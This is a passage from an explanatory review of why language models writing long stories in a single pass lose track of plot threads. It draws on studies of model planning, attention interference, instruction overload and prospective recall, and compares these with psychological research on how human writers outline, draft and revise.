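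The results were different when the models had to find a path through a graph. The prompt listed the links in random order, and the model had to get from node 1 to node 2, for example by writing 1, 11, 8, 2. On short paths, the activations held more information about the second of the two middle nodes than about the first, so the information did not fade steadily along the path. This would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

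A model trained with ordinary next-token prediction alone solved 92% of the short paths and 60% of the longer ones. Training it to predict several tokens at once did not consistently make it look further ahead. These tasks were much simpler than writing a story, but the results show that a next-token predictor can learn to look further ahead when the task requires it.

Each graph also had two correct paths and one decoy path that shared no middle nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked whether the activations held information about the correct path that the model did not write. For short paths, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

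This shows that the model had some information about an alternative, but not that it compared the two paths. It may have detected that both connected the start to the goal, then followed one without comparing them. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence, because the model used the second option when the first was no longer available.

### Do short horizons understate planning?

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that models can plan whole responses but seem short-sighted because their plans change as they write. They start from the result by Blondel and colleagues that an ideal next-token predictor takes all possible continuations into account. Their account uses Bayes' rule:

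$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here I is the text so far, s is a possible response, P(s) is how likely s is in general, and P(I | s) is how well s fits the text so far. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would write, so the model is less certain which responses fit it and at first relies more on P(s). As the model's own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the plan shifts toward a response that fits the request. A probe at the start would then predict later text badly because the plan has changed.

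In Yan and colleagues' first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Every list began with a different number. The researchers used the activations at each comma to predict later guesses, and the predictions were worse for guesses further ahead. But when they fixed the distance at eight tokens, or three guesses, the predictions improved as the list got longer. Late in the lists, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

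Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming firmer, but repetition could produce the same result. They used greedy decoding, which can easily lead a model into a regular pattern. If the guesses started to repeat, the activations would predict them as easily as they predict 0, 2, 4, 6. The statistical method could also use thousands of activation values to fit only 69 lists at each position, so some of the match could be coincidence.

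The second experiment had a known correct answer. Yan and colleagues gave each model 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and had it continue the list with 64 more. They then gave each model only the 64 numbers it had generated and had it continue again. If unfamiliar text causes a bad start, the second continuation should start closer to the true average than the first did.

| True average | Llama's first number after the real list | Llama's first number after its own list |
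|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

*Each figure is an average over 100 lists.*

Llama started much closer to the true average in some cases, especially at 10, but further from it at 30 and −30. For Qwen, none of the differences between the two continuations was statistically significant. As Yan and colleagues had predicted, both models tended to correct an initial bias while continuing the first list, but a bad first number doesn't show that the model had planned the numbers after it.

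Their account also conflicts with the usual explanation of exposure bias, in which a model's own text becomes less familiar to it as the text accumulates. The two accounts could both be right for different models and decoding methods. Self-conditioning is possible under either account, because familiar text can still contain mistakes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test free text, and their experiments don't show that a model can plan a chapter once it has written a few pages.

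### Newer models and longer distances

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, partly because researchers need access to the activations. Anthropic has also examined one of its larger models, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a May 2026 method in which one language model describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from that description. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" before writing that word. On its own, this is decoding evidence, and the model writing the descriptions might have guessed the rhyme from other information in the activations.

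Another 2026 study, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined the working notes that models write before an answer. It reports that a probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps. The probe worked further ahead mainly on tasks whose notes followed a regular pattern. The activations at the start of the notes did not contain a precise plan for the rest, even in a model trained for the task.

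These results show that a next-token predictor can have a plan, but the measured distances are tiny compared with a novel. The rhyme word in Ma and Rui's couplets was about eight tokens away, whereas the explanation for the missing key could be 90,000 tokens away. Pochinkov and colleagues could decode the subject of the next paragraph, but a mystery also depends on details such as who took the key and why.

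Current methods for detecting plans could miss longer ones, because they usually look for a single word or for information stored at a single token, and a plan for a plot might be spread over many tokens. The network's design also doesn't limit planning to one line. The activations at a token don't change when the model writes more text after it, so a plan from chapter one could remain available as long as chapter one stays in the context window.

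A convincing test for the mystery would resemble the one with "rabbit" and "green". Researchers would look inside the model, at the point where Ruth first speaks, for a representation of Tom as the visitor at the garden door. If they found one, they would replace Tom with another suspect and check whether the clues in later chapters point to the new suspect.

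## Keeping many threads in play at once

Late in the mystery about Edmund Vane, the inspector asks Ruth about the missing key again. She has hidden it in a drawer, and Tom has since moved it to his coat and then thrown it into the river. Her answer has to sound like her, match what she said in chapter three and avoid revealing the secret marriage. Even a model that has planned the ending has to use all this information in one short reply. A model is overloaded when it has to meet more demands like these at once than it can handle well.

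An overloaded model receives every earlier word of the story but fails to use some of them. This differs from running out of context, where the story outgrows the context window and the model no longer receives all of it.

### How a model finds an earlier fact

Attention works a little like a search. At each position, the network computes a query, which represents the kind of information that would help there, and compares it with a label on every earlier token to give that token a score. The network converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then blends information from the tokens in those proportions. It does this many times in every layer.

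Because the shares add up to 1, similar facts compete. "Drawer", "coat" and "river" all match a query about where the key is, and the first two stay in the text after the key has moved. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively switching off old entries. If the current location has score s_c and the k old locations have scores s_1 to s_k, the current location's share among them is

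$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose the river scores 1 point higher than each old location. Its share of the attention is 58% with two old locations and 21% with ten. If it scores 5 points higher, the shares are 99% and 94%. A network that scores current facts well above old ones can therefore handle many changes.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, use a similar formula for a simplified one-layer network and then test the idea in real models. They gave Qwen2.5-7B conversations in which a user changed a preference several times, and asked for the latest one. When the model answered with an old preference, its activations still contained the current one, to which a probe gave an average probability of 85%.

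To test the cause, Guo and colleagues also raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rose from 16% to 95%. This method requires knowing in advance which value is current, so it isn't a way to fix a novel, but the result is good evidence that the model was failing to select the current value.

Mentioning an old value again made the problem much worse. When an old preference was mentioned near the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old one 76% to 95% of the time. Some of these mentions could be read as a real change of mind, and labelling them as out of date cut the rate to 26%. Detective stories contain many such mentions, such as witnesses talking about where the key used to hang. Stronger models handle them better, and GPT-4o gave no old values in a follow-up test with clearly labelled mentions.

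### More facts in a text of the same length

Adding facts to a text usually makes it longer, and length alone hurts a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. A similar drop occurred when the relevant text came immediately before the question. A test of whether too many facts overload a model therefore has to keep the length constant.

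Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream updated each of 46 categories 125 or 350 times. The model then had to report the latest values for a given number of categories, and only that number varied. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost 100% of the time when asked for two categories and less than 5% of the time when asked for all 46. Telling models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

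The control isn't perfect, because reporting 46 values takes a longer answer than reporting two, and an early mistake could affect the values reported after it. The streams are also far more extreme than a novel, where a key might move three or four times.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on a similar task, including versions with fewer values to track. On average, the models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time with three values per category, but only 3% of the time with 300. They were better at giving the *first* value, which they got right 25% of the time with 300 values. People tend to show the opposite pattern, in which new information displaces old.

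Wang and Sun suggest that the transformer, the network design behind these models, has an inherently limited resistance to interference. Chattaraj and Raj's results count against a strict version of this claim, because the models they tested differed widely. On a combined score for latest values, with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 22 and Claude 4.5 Opus got 170.

Newer models can still fail when they have to work out the current state from a long history. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked about the current contents. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus 4.8's failures came from reaching the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state instead of the history.

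The model has to handle competition between similar facts in the logs, but it also has to carry out a long calculation, like the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, because each move depends on earlier moves. When only one variable changed and each change replaced the last value, GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly despite 256 old values. A mystery is mostly like this easier case, because the text usually gives the key's new location.

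### Many demands on one token

A network passes each token once through the same fixed number of layers, whether the token is a comma or the word that breaks a character's alibi. This can restrict what the network is able to compute, as Sinha and colleagues found when models added numbers without writing out the steps.

A model could do this work gradually, updating a record of the key, the alibi and the marriage as it writes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found no such record when they tested models on texts in which objects were placed, moved and removed. The models gathered the relevant facts at the last token, once the question was clear. If stories work the same way, the network has to collect everything relevant to Ruth's answer at about the moment it generates her words.

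Experiments with instructions roughly show how many demands a model can handle. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A statistical model separated the effect of the number of rules from those of text length and word position. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of words to replace.

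Overload means that adding one demand makes a model worse at the others. Scores that require a response to satisfy every instruction can exaggerate it. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that these joint scores fell steadily as the number of instructions rose to ten, while success on individual instructions held up better. Kutomanov cites a joint score of 21% from this work. If the ten instructions were independent, success on each would be about 86%, since 0.857^10 is about 0.21. A model can therefore fail somewhere in a long list even if the tenth instruction makes the other nine no harder.

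*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) found that models followed a formatting instruction less often when the prompt also contained separate tasks. Adding five arithmetic problems cut compliance from 86–89% to 67–72%, depending on the model. The formatting instruction could also reduce accuracy on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 78% to 68% when it had to follow one.

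When an arithmetic problem was added, models still avoided commas or forbidden words quite reliably, but compliance with an instruction to end on a particular phrase fell by 17 to 50 percentage points. These figures rest on only six prompts per type of instruction. A mystery involves both kinds of instruction, since the writer must keep the marriage secret in every sentence and explain the key once, after tens of thousands of words. In Mittal's tests, making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%.

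### Reading a long story

Fiction.liveBench tests whether models can follow long stories. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from the website Fiction.live, and answering them requires working out what characters know, the order of events and what the text only implies. Each story comes in several lengths, from the full original down to a version that keeps little beyond the key details, so the same question can be asked with different amounts of surrounding text.

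The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The whole mystery is shorter than that. In a later comparison from The Decoder, o3's accuracy dropped sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed stable. These scores are from 2025, and with 36 questions a single answer can change a score by almost three points. Even so, they show that models could already answer difficult questions about a novel-length story.

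Other tests found large losses at much shorter lengths. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes a test by Adobe researchers in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must say which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the text share no useful words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on a short prompt to 70% on one of 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 88% to 30%.

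Clues in a mystery are often related even though the sentences describing them don't mention each other. A muddy boot in the hall is relevant to the garden door, for example, but a search based on matching words would not connect them.

People also find complicated stories hard to follow. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested 48 people and a range of models on where things were in a narrative and how they had changed. People did worse as the narrative became more complex, but not as it became longer. A model with 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, did as well as the people, and contemporary models did far better. So models are not generally worse than people at tracking such facts when asked about them.

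### Recalling a thread without a question

While writing chapter twenty, the model has to recognize that the key matters without being asked where it is. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right time without a prompt.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of recall using the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later says, "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello. For comparison, the researchers added a direct question about where the cello was.

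GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time when asked about facts from conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But when it had to bring up the same facts without being asked, its success rate fell from above 90% in the shortest conversations to below 40% in the longest. A high score on a reading test therefore doesn't show that a model will bring up those facts while writing.

Zhang and colleagues also added an unrelated request to the user's last message. For example, the user might mention arriving and also ask for help with something else.

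| Model | Short conversation | Short, with another request | 40,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens, with another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 51% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 93% | 64% | 62% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 93% | 78% |

*Share of cases in which the model gave the needed reminder.*

This is some of the clearest evidence that overload and length are separate problems. The added request makes a conversation only slightly longer, yet for GPT-4.1 it did more damage than about 37,000 tokens of extra conversation. The effects of overload and length also add up, even for GPT-5.2.

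GPT-5.2 may have succeeded partly by giving too many reminders. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. In a novel, the same habit would repeat plot details needlessly, for example by having the inspector mention the key in every chapter.

Labelling a fact as important in advance helped a lot. On tasks about the location or condition of things, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder 57% of the time in short conversations, and 100% of the time if the user had asked for a heads-up when first mentioning the fact. At 40,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 32% of the time without that request and 81% with it. When a model writes a story in a single pass, nothing labels the key as a thread unless the story's wording makes it stand out.

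Indirect recall isn't always this poor. *Keep It InMind* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini used a relevant fact from its context in 84% of cases where the question seemed unrelated to that fact. But the model still had a problem to solve in those cases, whereas a story can continue smoothly without the key.

For stories, the closest evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who revealed summaries of novels a little at a time and tested whether models could detect when a later event resolved an earlier setup. With a prompt that drew attention to foreshadowing, GPT-4.1-mini detected 58% of these events and Llama 3.1 8B detected 26%. The summaries were much shorter than novels, so context limits can't explain the misses.

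### The number of threads in a story

No study has isolated the effect of the number of threads in generated prose. An experiment could have a model write the mystery at a fixed length with one, two, three or more threads, and measure how often it resolved each one. If the model resolved each thread less often as the number of threads grew, that would be evidence of overload. If the rate stayed the same, a book with more threads would still have more loose ends, but only because there were more threads to leave unresolved.

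Existing studies cover parts of this. *CS4* (2024) varied the number of constraints on a story and found a tradeoff between meeting them and staying coherent. As the number rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2 kept its stories coherent by ignoring more of them. But a constraint on what a story must include is not a thread, because one sentence may satisfy it. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has a judge look for abandoned threads, such as a mystery from the first scene that no later scene mentions, but this scoring rule doesn't vary the number of threads.

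Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, a test in which the prompt sets requirements for particular places in a long text. Qwen2-72B met only 24% of them in texts of 16,000 tokens. The task resembles planting and resolving clues in the right chapters, but the model is now old, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the number of requirements from the effect of length.

The content of a thread probably matters too. Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, found that GPT-4-level models could write causally sound short stories, but that giving characters consistent intentions and putting them in conflict was harder and required reasoning models. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) found that a generated story could stay consistent by changing little, or become eventful but contradict what it had already established. A story may therefore have few contradictions because it gave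 the model little to keep track of.

### How much newer models have improved

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones use long contexts much better. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* revisited the test with 2026 models, which could handle roughly ten times as many instructions as the earlier ones.

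Models have also become better at telling similar passages apart. In the MRCR test, a model must reproduce the reply to a particular one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* (2026) reports that with eight such requests and 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, about twice GPT-5.4's 36.6%. Progress has not been steady, though. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at 1 million tokens, but the later Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%.

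These gains make it much easier for a model to find a fact when it knows what to look for. At the length of an ordinary novel, a strong current model should rarely give the wrong location for the key when asked. The gains are weaker evidence that a model will notice that the key matters in a scene where nobody mentions it. A list of 500 required words doesn't test this, because the prompt names every word. GPT-5.2's results show that reasoning reduces this problem too, but the model still missed 22% of the reminders when it had to handle both a long conversation and another request.

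Reasoning may help because a model can write "Where is the key now?" in its notes and then answer it. This replaces unprompted recall with answering a direct question, which models do well. A model writing in a single pass can only ask that question in the story itself.

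## How human writers plan, draft and revise

People also find long texts hard to write, although a novelist who loses track of a spare key can stop, go back to chapter three and change the passage. Psychologists usually explain the difficulty by saying that thinking of ideas, putting them into sentences and checking the result all draw on the same small working memory. The same explanation might apply to language models, since an overloaded model looks like an overloaded writer, but that depends on how people write and which of their limits a model shares.

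### The Flower and Hayes model

John Hayes and Linda Flower published the classic account of the writing process in 1980. They asked people to think aloud as they wrote. *Writing Research from a Cognitive Perspective* (2016) explains that psychologists had already used this method to study chess and logic puzzles.

The model has three processes. In planning, the writer sets goals, thinks of ideas and organizes them. In translating, the writer turns the ideas into sentences, and in reviewing, the writer rereads and improves the text. Someone drafting Ruth's answer about midnight might stop to decide whether she is lying, write her line, notice that it conflicts with Tom's story and go back to planning, all within a minute.

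A fourth part, the monitor, governs the switching. According to Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, it was meant only to represent a writer's habit of either doing all the planning first or mixing it with drafting, though it looks like a supervisor in the original diagram.

Hayes has since dropped the monitor from the model, along with planning and reviewing as separate processes. Hayes treats writing down a plan as a small writing task that helps with a larger one, because a written plan, like an essay, takes ideas, sentences and checking. That description also fits a reasoning model's notes. People can also keep a short plan in their heads without writing it down.

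People who think aloud can report only what they are conscious of, so Hayes and Flower learned the least about how writers form sentences, which is the part of writing closest to what a language model does.

### Telling knowledge and transforming it

Children do little of this planning, yet most of their essays make sense. Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, explain this with a procedure called knowledge telling. The writer takes a cue from the assignment, the type of text or what is already written, finds something related in memory, checks that it seems appropriate and writes it down. An argument, for example, cues the writer to look for reasons. Each new sentence can then supply the next cue. The essay is coherent because related ideas are already linked in the writer's memory, so the writer never has to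 work on coherence directly.

In knowledge transforming, the writer works out both what to believe about the subject and how to achieve the text's purpose, and each can change the other. Someone who wants a more convincing argument might look for an example, find that the best one supports the opposite view, and change both their opinion and the essay.

Bereiter and colleagues tested for the difference by asking 36 schoolchildren and six adults to think aloud while planning a one-page essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. They rated each writer's main point and counted how many of six kinds of planning step the writer used, such as searching for a main point, narrowing the topic or checking whether all the ideas fit together.

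| Main point in the plan | Example | Writers | Kinds of step used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, or repeats the topic | "No, I don't think students should choose" | 24 | 0.17 |
| Qualifies the topic | "Children in high school should choose, but not in grade school" | 14 | 1.14 |
| Adds a distinct idea | "The degree of choice should increase with age" | 4 | 4.75 |

Writers who only repeated the topic typically reached their main point after about 15 seconds, while the others took more than six minutes. All four writers in the last row were adults, who differ from children in many ways besides how they plan. But even within the same age group, writers who used more kinds of step tended to have better main points (a correlation of 0.49).

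In a second experiment, students wrote about an occupation that people don't appreciate enough and then judged statements of their essay's main point. Some statements were deliberately misleading. One, for example, gave vandalism as the main point of an essay about school caretakers. Among students who saw only a misleading statement, seven of eight fifth-graders said it was clearer than their own essay, but only one of eight eleventh-graders did. Bereiter and colleagues suggest that the younger children had never aimed at a main point.

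Knowledge telling resembles single-pass generation, because a model also works from the request, the text so far and what it has learned about the type of text. But the results can be very different. A model's training text probably includes many essays on education, so the model could write "the degree of choice should increase with age" without working it out. Bereiter and colleagues allow for the same thing in people, since a writer who has argued about an issue before may remember a finished point. Writing a new mystery is a harder test because the solution has to fit that story's clues.

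Hayes later divided knowledge telling into three strategies and wrote a computer program for each. In the simplest, each sentence can take its topic from the one before, so a text might wander from Ruth to keys to iron mines even though neighbouring sentences are connected. The second keeps to a single topic. The most complex can open subtopics and keeps a stack of unfinished ones, always returning to the most recent. In the children's essays that Hayes analysed, this third structure became the most common after sixth grade.

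Even a stack, which requires the most recently opened question to be closed first, would be too simple to track the mystery's open questions. The inspector may turn from the key to the alibi, then to the marriage, and return to the key before resolving either of the others.

### Kellogg's outline experiments

The psychologist Ronald Kellogg tested whether writers could reduce their load by outlining first or by writing a rough draft and polishing it later.

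In *Writing Performance*, Kellogg (1987) had college students write letters. Those who prepared a written outline wrote better letters and spent more time putting ideas into words, but were no more efficient overall. Writing a rough draft instead of a polished one changed when students reviewed their work but did not affect quality. In a survey, science and engineering faculty who outlined more often were also more productive writers, though this may be because productive writers are more organized.

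*Attentional Overload And Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1988) looked at how outlines help writers. Kellogg interrupted people as they wrote, measured how quickly they reacted and asked whether they had been planning, translating or reviewing. A slow reaction suggests that writing was taking up a lot of attention.

In the first experiment, judges rated documents higher when the writers had prepared a written outline. A rough draft again brought no benefit. In the second, an outline that writers prepared only in their heads improved their documents as much as a written one.

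Kellogg concluded that written and mental outlines both relieved overload, because they let writers spend more of their drafting time turning ideas into sentences. For example, an author who has already decided that a character is lying can concentrate on how she lies while drafting the scene. Kellogg also concluded that the written outline was not serving as an external memory. If it helped simply by storing ideas, a mental outline should help less.

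Outlines gave only limited relief, because they changed how writers divided their time but did not reduce the effort each process took.

### Three ways to prepare an essay

In *Effects of planning strategies on writing dynamics and final texts* (2018), Limpo and Alves pointed out that Kellogg had not tested whether writers' texts improved because they spent their time differently. They recruited 63 psychology undergraduates in Portugal to write a persuasive essay about *praxe académica*, a controversial set of initiation rites for new students.

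One group of 21 filled in a form with boxes for a premise, arguments, counterarguments and a conclusion, arranging their ideas in levels. Another 21 wrote a plain list of ideas. Both groups had up to ten minutes to plan and could look at their plans while writing. The remaining 21 did a memory test with letters and numbers instead of planning.

Each student then typed an essay for 15 to 25 minutes. About every 30 seconds, a beep sounded, and the student had to press one key as fast as possible and then another to report whether they were planning, translating or revising. Psychologists call this the triple-task method, because people write, react and report.

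| | Structured outline | List of ideas | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 3.83 | 3.79 |
| Persuasiveness (8-point scale) | 4.58 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Arguments, rebuttals and similar elements | 10.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Words per minute | 21.8 | 20.2 | 17.2 |

*Averages after statistical adjustment for differences in reaction time and, except for words per minute, text length.*

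The structured outline raised essay quality by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with either of the other groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average essay from the outline group would rank above about 73% of the essays written without a plan.

Like the students who wrote an outline, those who wrote a list spent several minutes thinking about the topic, but their essays were no better than those of students who hadn't planned at all. Extra thinking time therefore can't explain why outlining led to better essays.

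The form may have helped partly by reminding students what an argument needs. When Limpo and Alves adjusted for the number of counterarguments, the advantage in quality remained but was only marginally significant. Each group had only 21 students, so the true size of the effect is also uncertain.

As in Kellogg's work, students with a structured outline concentrated on translating for the first two thirds of the session. But how students divided their time had little reliable connection with the quality of their essays. This counts against Kellogg's explanation, though Limpo and Alves think it is too early to reject it, because they had counted how often each process occurred and not how well students carried it out.

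Limpo and Alves also describe an experiment, published by Kellogg in 1990, in which outlining helped students most when they received only a topic. It helped less when they also received ideas, and not at all when they received the ideas in a suggested order. Clustering, which means drawing ideas as a network, produced more ideas than outlining but no better texts.

Reduced overload could explain part of this, since a writer with a ready-made order has less left to plan. It explains less well why lists and clusters fail, because they also move some of the thinking to before the draft. An outline may help mainly by making the writer decide how the ideas fit together. A writer listing ideas for the mystery would put down "key, alibi, marriage", while a writer outlining it would also note that the marriage is the reason for the false alibi.

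### What competes for working memory

The evidence that writing strains working memory is stronger than the evidence that outlines relieve the strain. In *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes*, Kellogg (2001) had students write stories, descriptions and persuasive texts while responding to signals. Stories were presumably easier to plan because students had more practice with them. When planning was easy, students reacted faster to the signals during planning, translating and reviewing, as if easier planning had left more attention for the other two processes. Kellogg concluded that the three compete for a common resource.

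*Working Memory in Written Composition* (Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) reviews 17 years of research on how writers use working memory. It divides working memory into a central executive, which directs attention, and separate stores for inner speech and for images. The research strongly supports the claim that planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing all depend on the central executive. Translating also uses inner speech. Planning uses the store for images when the ideas can be pictured, so a writer would probably use it more to plan the layout of Edmund Vane's study than to plan an abstract motive.

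Even so, Kellogg and colleagues write that writers plan, form sentences and review throughout their work, though the text may go through stages, from notes to a first draft to a second. In Limpo and Alves's experiment, the students who had no plan started typing about five seconds after the instructions and planned as they wrote.

### Writers who begin without an outline

Many successful authors don't outline. *Should You Outline?* cites Stephen King's advice on escaping the "tyranny of the outline" and E. L. Doctorow's remark that "planning to write is not writing". Writing guides also give conflicting advice on outlining, partly because they use the term differently.

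Lansman (1991), in *Organize First or Write First?*, recommends drafting first. Memory works by association, with each idea leading to others, so nobody can survey everything they know about a topic at once. In Lansman's method, the writer first writes freely without looking back, then picks out the main and supporting points, writes a new draft around them and edits it.

Lansman bases this argument on experience and general psychology, and acknowledges that hard evidence is lacking. But Lansman and colleagues once tried to outline eight magazine articles they considered well organized, and they couldn't agree on the top-level headings of any of them, which raises doubts about neat outlines.

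David Galbraith's research suggests why drafting might produce ideas. *The role of different components of working memory in writing* (Galbraith, Hallam and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes between retrieving ideas a writer already has and forming new ones. Short notes suit retrieval because they are easy to compare and rearrange. New ideas come more readily when the writer writes in full sentences and follows associations instead of a structure. The two ways of working conflict, so a strategy that helps with one may hinder the other.

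Galbraith and colleagues also expect the best strategy to vary from person to person. In earlier studies, people who adjust their behaviour to suit an audience got new ideas from making notes, while those who don't adjust it got new ideas from drafting. Limpo and Alves cite a similar result by Baaijen and colleagues (2014), in which outlining helped some writers but not those who see writing as a way to express and develop their own thoughts.

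Outlining also takes working memory. Galbraith and colleagues had 96 undergraduates list ideas about legalizing cannabis for five minutes, outline an article for ten and write it for thirty. Students who had to remember the positions of shapes on a screen while outlining added fewer new ideas than students with no extra task. Remembering the shapes themselves seemed to reduce new ideas less, but the difference between the two memory tasks was not statistically significant. Outlining may therefore move part of the load on working memory to before drafting without removing it.

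Experience with outlining also matters. De Smet, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2012) gave an electronic outlining tool to 58 ninth-graders who had already discussed their topic. The tool had no significant effect the first time they used it, but repeated use improved the structure of their texts.

### Memory for earlier chapters

A person can hold only a few ideas in mind at a time, so a novelist writing chapter twenty no longer has most of chapter three in working memory. A model still has chapter three in its context window but can fail to select the right fact from it, as in Guo and colleagues' test with changing preferences. A second spare key could therefore appear in a human draft because the writer no longer had the first in mind, and in a generated draft because the model failed to select that fact. The novelist can recover the fact by rereading chapter three, which is already in the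 model's context.

Kellogg's result with mental outlines doesn't carry over easily to models either. The closest equivalent in a model is a plan in its activations, and the plans researchers have found there are short, such as a rhyme or the subject of the next paragraph. A model also has no private memory, so if it picks a mystery's culprit at random without writing the choice down, it can't keep that choice. A written outline may therefore help a model by serving as external memory, an explanation Kellogg rejected for people. An outline may also serve this purpose for a novelist, since a plan for 80,000 words is much harder to keep in mind than a plan for a college essay.

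### Time for difficult decisions

People can take longer over hard decisions. The better planners in Bereiter and colleagues' experiment spent minutes on a main point before they started the essay. A model has the same number of layers for every token, so it can do more computation for a hard decision only by generating more tokens. In a single pass, all of those tokens become part of the text.

Kellogg's version of overload is hard to apply to a model that writes in a single pass. An outline lets people spend less of their drafting time on planning and more on wording. A single pass has no separate periods for planning and wording, because the same computation has to settle what Ruth says and how she says it. Extra demands do make models perform worse. For example, an added request caused GPT-4.1 to miss reminders. This resembles human overload, but no one has yet shown that it has a similar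 cause.

Comparing human writers with models explains more when the difficulty lies in the task itself. Finding a culprit who fits clues already on the page is hard for both. A person who starts with a list of threads but hasn't decided how they connect will have the same trouble as a model when Ruth first speaks. Planning how the threads connect would help both, even if neither was overloaded.

### Rereading and revision

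An author who starts without an outline seems to work like a model writing in a single pass, except that the author can revise the draft before publishing it. In Lansman's method, free writing is only the first of four steps. An author who discovers in chapter thirty that Ruth and Tom are married can go back and add a wedding ring to chapter two. A single-pass model could also introduce the marriage by chance in chapter thirty, but it couldn't change chapter two to match. The success of novelists who don't outline is therefore weak evidence that a model can do without a plan.

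People also revise text before they write it down. Hayes notes that writers who think aloud often produce more language than they write down, which means they try out phrases and reject some. In ordinary single-pass sampling, the software keeps every token it draws.

People can review their work as they write either a rough or a polished draft, so Kellogg's comparison of the two doesn't show that revision is unimportant. In the letter-writing experiment, the type of draft affected when students reviewed. The students without a plan in Limpo and Alves's experiment could also reread and change what they had typed. No one in these experiments was asked to write without changing anything, so the results can't show how much worse people would write if they couldn't revise.

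Being able to revise doesn't guarantee a better text. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that writers miss their own mistakes partly because they read familiar sentences less attentively than a new reader would. When first-year college students revise, they tend to correct spelling and grammar but leave the organization alone. Hayes and David Wallace suspected that the students could do more but misunderstood what revising involves. In 1991 they reported that eight minutes of instruction on what experienced revisers do greatly improved the students' revisions.

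## What changes when a plan, notes or revision are added

Software can give a language model an outline, notes on the story so far and a chance to rewrite, all of which novelists use. Each addition tests an explanation of why single-pass text loses coherence. If a model contradicts itself because it fails to use facts from earlier chapters, notes that repeat those facts should reduce contradictions. If it starts plot threads before their endings are planned, an outline should help it resolve them. If the main problem is that it can't change what it has already written, revision should help even without an outline.

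### What a fair comparison needs

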